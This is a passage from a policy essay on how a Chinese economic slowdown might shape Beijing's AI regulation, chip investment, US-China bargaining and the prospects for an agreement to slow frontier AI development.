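| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% | Catching up | Few rules, heavy investment |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Level or ahead | Large fines, rules for algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules for generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | Weak | Confident, after DeepSeek | Mixed |

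The clearest case of China loosening its AI rules came in 2023. In April, its internet regulator published draft rules requiring "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all of an AI model's training data and output, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules, issued in July just after youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent, were much easier to meet. The NDRC, the economic planning agency, also signed them. China put off its plans for a general AI law too.

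But the weak economy may not have been the main reason for the change. ChatGPT had recently shown that China was behind, and the United States had restricted its chip supply. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes the change as probably an attempt to support Chinese developers in a geopolitical contest. The rules were also light from 2017 to 2020, when the economy was healthy, which suggests that technology matters more than growth.

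Since 2025 the two influences have pulled in opposite directions, which makes this period a better test. Despite China's weak economy, the government introduced labelling rules for AI-generated content. Provincial officials also reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors, and some DeepSeek staff reportedly handed in their passports. But these measures did little to stop companies from training and selling models. Singer and Sheehan expect Beijing to add more controls if the economy improves.

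Unemployment could even lead to stricter rules. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a sharp rise over two years in fears that AI will displace workers, among ordinary people and apparently among senior officials. The party is also worried about the public's anxiety itself. A recession would therefore probably bring lighter rules for companies that develop models and stricter ones for employers who want to replace staff with AI. This is conjecture, but it fits the State Council's cautious advice of October 2026 on AI and jobs.

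### Spreading AI or racing to the frontier

A government can try to build the most capable AI system in the world, or it can try to get ordinary AI into as many workplaces as possible. A textile mill does not need the newest model to find flaws in cloth. Last year's may be good enough, and the mill's managers will care more about cameras, training and price. A country that races to the frontier spends its money on huge training runs, hoping that the best system will bring economic or military advantages that a slightly worse one would not.

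*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says that American laboratories have mostly focused on models that need enormous computing power, while China has built its approach around open development and rapid use. The Carnegie Endowment reports that China's State Council adopted a plan in August 2025 to spread AI through six areas, from scientific research to government.

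A government that wants growth soon has good reasons to prefer spreading AI. The mill saves money in its first year and pays most of the cost itself. No province could afford to train its own frontier models, but Singer and Sheehan note that free open-weight models let local governments build applications for a fraction of the cost. Spreading AI also requires fewer of the chips that China finds hardest to get.

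Even so, spreading AI depends on AI developers continuing to train new models. If a recession stopped Alibaba and DeepSeek from doing so, Chinese factories would have to work with ageing ones. Using AI also takes computing power, which is scarce. And spreading AI does little for weak demand, since it strengthens production in an economy that needs households to spend more, as Axios' *The global stakes of China's slowdown* points out.

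Beijing currently pursues both aims but funds them differently. The heaviest state support for AI goes to chipmaking, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. Rhodium expects chipmaking to keep receiving the most support, and frontier laboratories little, even if the state invests more aggressively. The effort to build the best model is led mostly by private companies. A weak economy could therefore slow that effort by reducing those companies' cash, even if the leadership's aims stayed the same.

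### Would a weaker China take more risks?

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, two American scholars of international relations, argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that China is most dangerous when its rise stalls. A country that has grown fast for decades builds up ambitions and rivals. If growth then slows and the rivals unite against it, its leaders may conclude that their chances will only get worse. For example, if they think they would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a confrontation now and a 20 per cent chance in ten years, they have a reason to act now, even though they might prefer ten more years of peace.

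In AI, taking more risks could mean releasing models with less safety testing, taking over private companies' chips for a state project, or stealing more technology. The worst case is an attack on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. The government may also be tempted to blame foreigners for a recession.

Brands and Beckley's main historical examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. Japan's case looks worryingly similar to the U.S.-Chinese dispute over chips, because the United States cut off Japan's oil supply in 1941 and Japan's leaders chose to fight before their reserves ran out.

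Other countries in trouble behaved differently. Japan did not become aggressive after 1990, and the Soviet Union gave up its empire in Eastern Europe without a war. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, who studied great powers since 1870, found that most of those in relative decline cut back their commitments. China's leaders also probably don't think their chances are getting worse. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

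China's behaviour towards the United States in 2026 gives this theory little support. As growth slowed, the two governments extended their trade truce and their presidents met several times. But the theory is about how leaders act over roughly a decade, so one calm year with record exports can't refute it. If exports collapsed and the chip controls held, China would look much more like the countries Brands and Beckley describe.

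### Would it bargain instead?

A government with less money has more to gain from a truce. The Soviet Union is the usual example. In 1987, with its economy stagnating, it agreed with the United States to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles.

China's growth was so dependent on exports that Beijing had an obvious reason to avoid a trade war, and it made several deals in 2026. In September, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on a US$30 billion arrangement to reduce tariffs on both sides, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the two countries extended their truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. China suspended a 24 per cent retaliatory tariff on American goods and extended its waivers for exports of rare earths and other critical minerals (bdnews24, 2026).

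But the truce could just as easily be a bargain between two countries that can hurt each other. The United States postponed its tariffs too. China has leverage from its near-monopoly on refining rare earths, and its trade surplus had passed US$1 trillion by October.

China conceded very little on AI, and nothing it agreed to obliges it to train fewer models or buy fewer chips. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*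 (2026) from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency.

On 19 November, the US rule on data centres abroad took effect while Trump was Xi's guest at a summit in Shenzhen. Xi complained there of "trade protectionism", but the mood remained friendly. China might have held back because it was weak and wanted to protect its exports, or because it was confident and expected to manage without American chips, and we can't tell which from the summit.

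### Does security come first?

Beijing may protect AI spending even if the economy weakens, because it considers the technology essential to national security. Spending in 2026 supports this view. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) reports that total Chinese investment fell from January to July, while investment in information services, chips and circuit boards rose sharply. The state's science budget grew when many other budgets shrank. AI is also cheap to protect, since computing costs little more than half a per cent of GDP a year, whereas the Soviet military burdened the whole economy.

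There are two problems with this argument. BOFIT thinks the growth probably comes from data centres built by large online companies, so it shows the priorities of Alibaba and Tencent at least as much as those of the state. And if a recession left those companies without enough cash to buy servers, political priority alone would not be enough. Beijing would have to lend them the money or order its banks to do so.

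This view fits 2026 best of the three, at least for the parts of AI that the state pays for. The bargaining view describes China's trade policy fairly well. The two views are compatible because a truce that protects exports also protects the profits and taxes that pay for chips. Manishi Raychaudhuri, an investor writing for bdnews24, suggests that even a global AI slowdown might only strengthen Beijing's preference for production over consumption.

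### Would US controls hurt more in a recession?

Export controls make computing more expensive for Chinese companies, which have to replace imported chips with worse Chinese ones. Suppose a company has 12 billion yuan, and a unit of computing costs 1 billion with imported chips and 3 billion with Chinese ones. It can buy 12 units without the controls and 4 with them. If a recession cuts its budget by a quarter, it can buy 9 without the controls and 3 with them. The controls reduce its computing by two-thirds in both cases, so the recession does not increase the share it loses.

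That changes if the company needs a minimum amount. If a competitive training run takes 3.5 units, the company could manage it under controls in a good year, or in a recession without controls, but not in a recession under controls. This could matter for smaller laboratories, which are already close to that minimum.

Measures that drive away foreign customers might hurt Chinese companies more than chip controls would, because income from abroad is harder to replace when customers at home have less to spend. Sinica Podcast reports that American officials are considering one such measure, which would make US companies disclose publicly when they use Chinese models.

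Critics of the controls say they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued this for years, although Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling to China. MERICS agrees that American policy turned self-reliance from an old ambition into a necessity. A recession could strengthen the argument in one respect, because companies short of cash want the cheapest computing, and without the controls many would choose Nvidia over Huawei unless Beijing stopped them. The controls keep those customers for Huawei when it needs them most. But the customers would have less to spend, and guaranteed sales do not provide the machines and memory that Chinese factories lack. Whether the controls would help or harm Chinese chipmaking overall in a recession is conjecture.

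Stan reports that Logan Wright of Rhodium Group thinks a shortage of finance "will be probably more decisive" in the long run than a shortage of chips. If he is right, further controls would benefit the United States less than their supporters expect, because Chinese companies could not afford many more chips anyway. It would also be risky for Washington to treat a Chinese recession as proof that the United States has won. Rhodium's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the American belief that the United States could "lock in" its lead.

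### Would it be easier to agree on a slower pace?

Some people in China and the United States have discussed slowing the development of frontier AI to allow more time for safety work. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of Carnegie found that Chinese officials pushed back against the idea, while China's technology and policy communities were sceptical but did not reject it. They found much the same reaction in the United States. No agreement to slow development exists, so any claim about how a recession would affect one is conjecture.

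If China were in a recession, an agreement to limit growth in computing would require it to give up less, and the United States would bear a larger share of the sacrifice. Suppose American developers have six units of computing and Chinese developers one, and both normally grow 2.5-fold a year. An agreement limits both to 1.5-fold. In a normal year, the United States ends up with 9 units instead of 15, and China with 1.5 instead of 2.5. If a recession would have held China to 1.5 units anyway, the agreement doesn't reduce its computing, and it stops the United States from widening its six-to-one lead. Beijing would have more reason to sign, but Washington would question giving up six units when China gives up none.

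American negotiators might still accept a deal, because a longer lead would give them less to fear from slowing down and China might be easier to negotiate with in a recession than after a recovery. Chinese negotiators might refuse any deal that fixed the ratio at six to one, especially if they expected to catch up later. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

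Past talks suggest that economic weakness is not enough to produce an agreement. In May 2024, with China's property crisis well under way, the American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva. The American delegation brought technical experts to talk about safety, but the Chinese diplomats had other priorities and the talks stalled. Chinese concern about safety was growing at the time, but Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that it was still tied to competition.

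Checking compliance would also be harder in a recession. If China bought fewer chips, American inspectors could not easily tell whether it was keeping its promise or had run out of money. If it had run out of money, it might start buying more again as soon as it could afford to. Even the planned incident channel needs institutions that do not exist yet. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about.

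An agreement would have the best chance if it limited only the largest training runs and left everyone free to use existing models. A Chinese government that wanted growth could then keep spreading AI through its factories and offices. Some American companies might also quietly welcome such an agreement, since a limit that also bound their rivals would let them spend less without falling behind.
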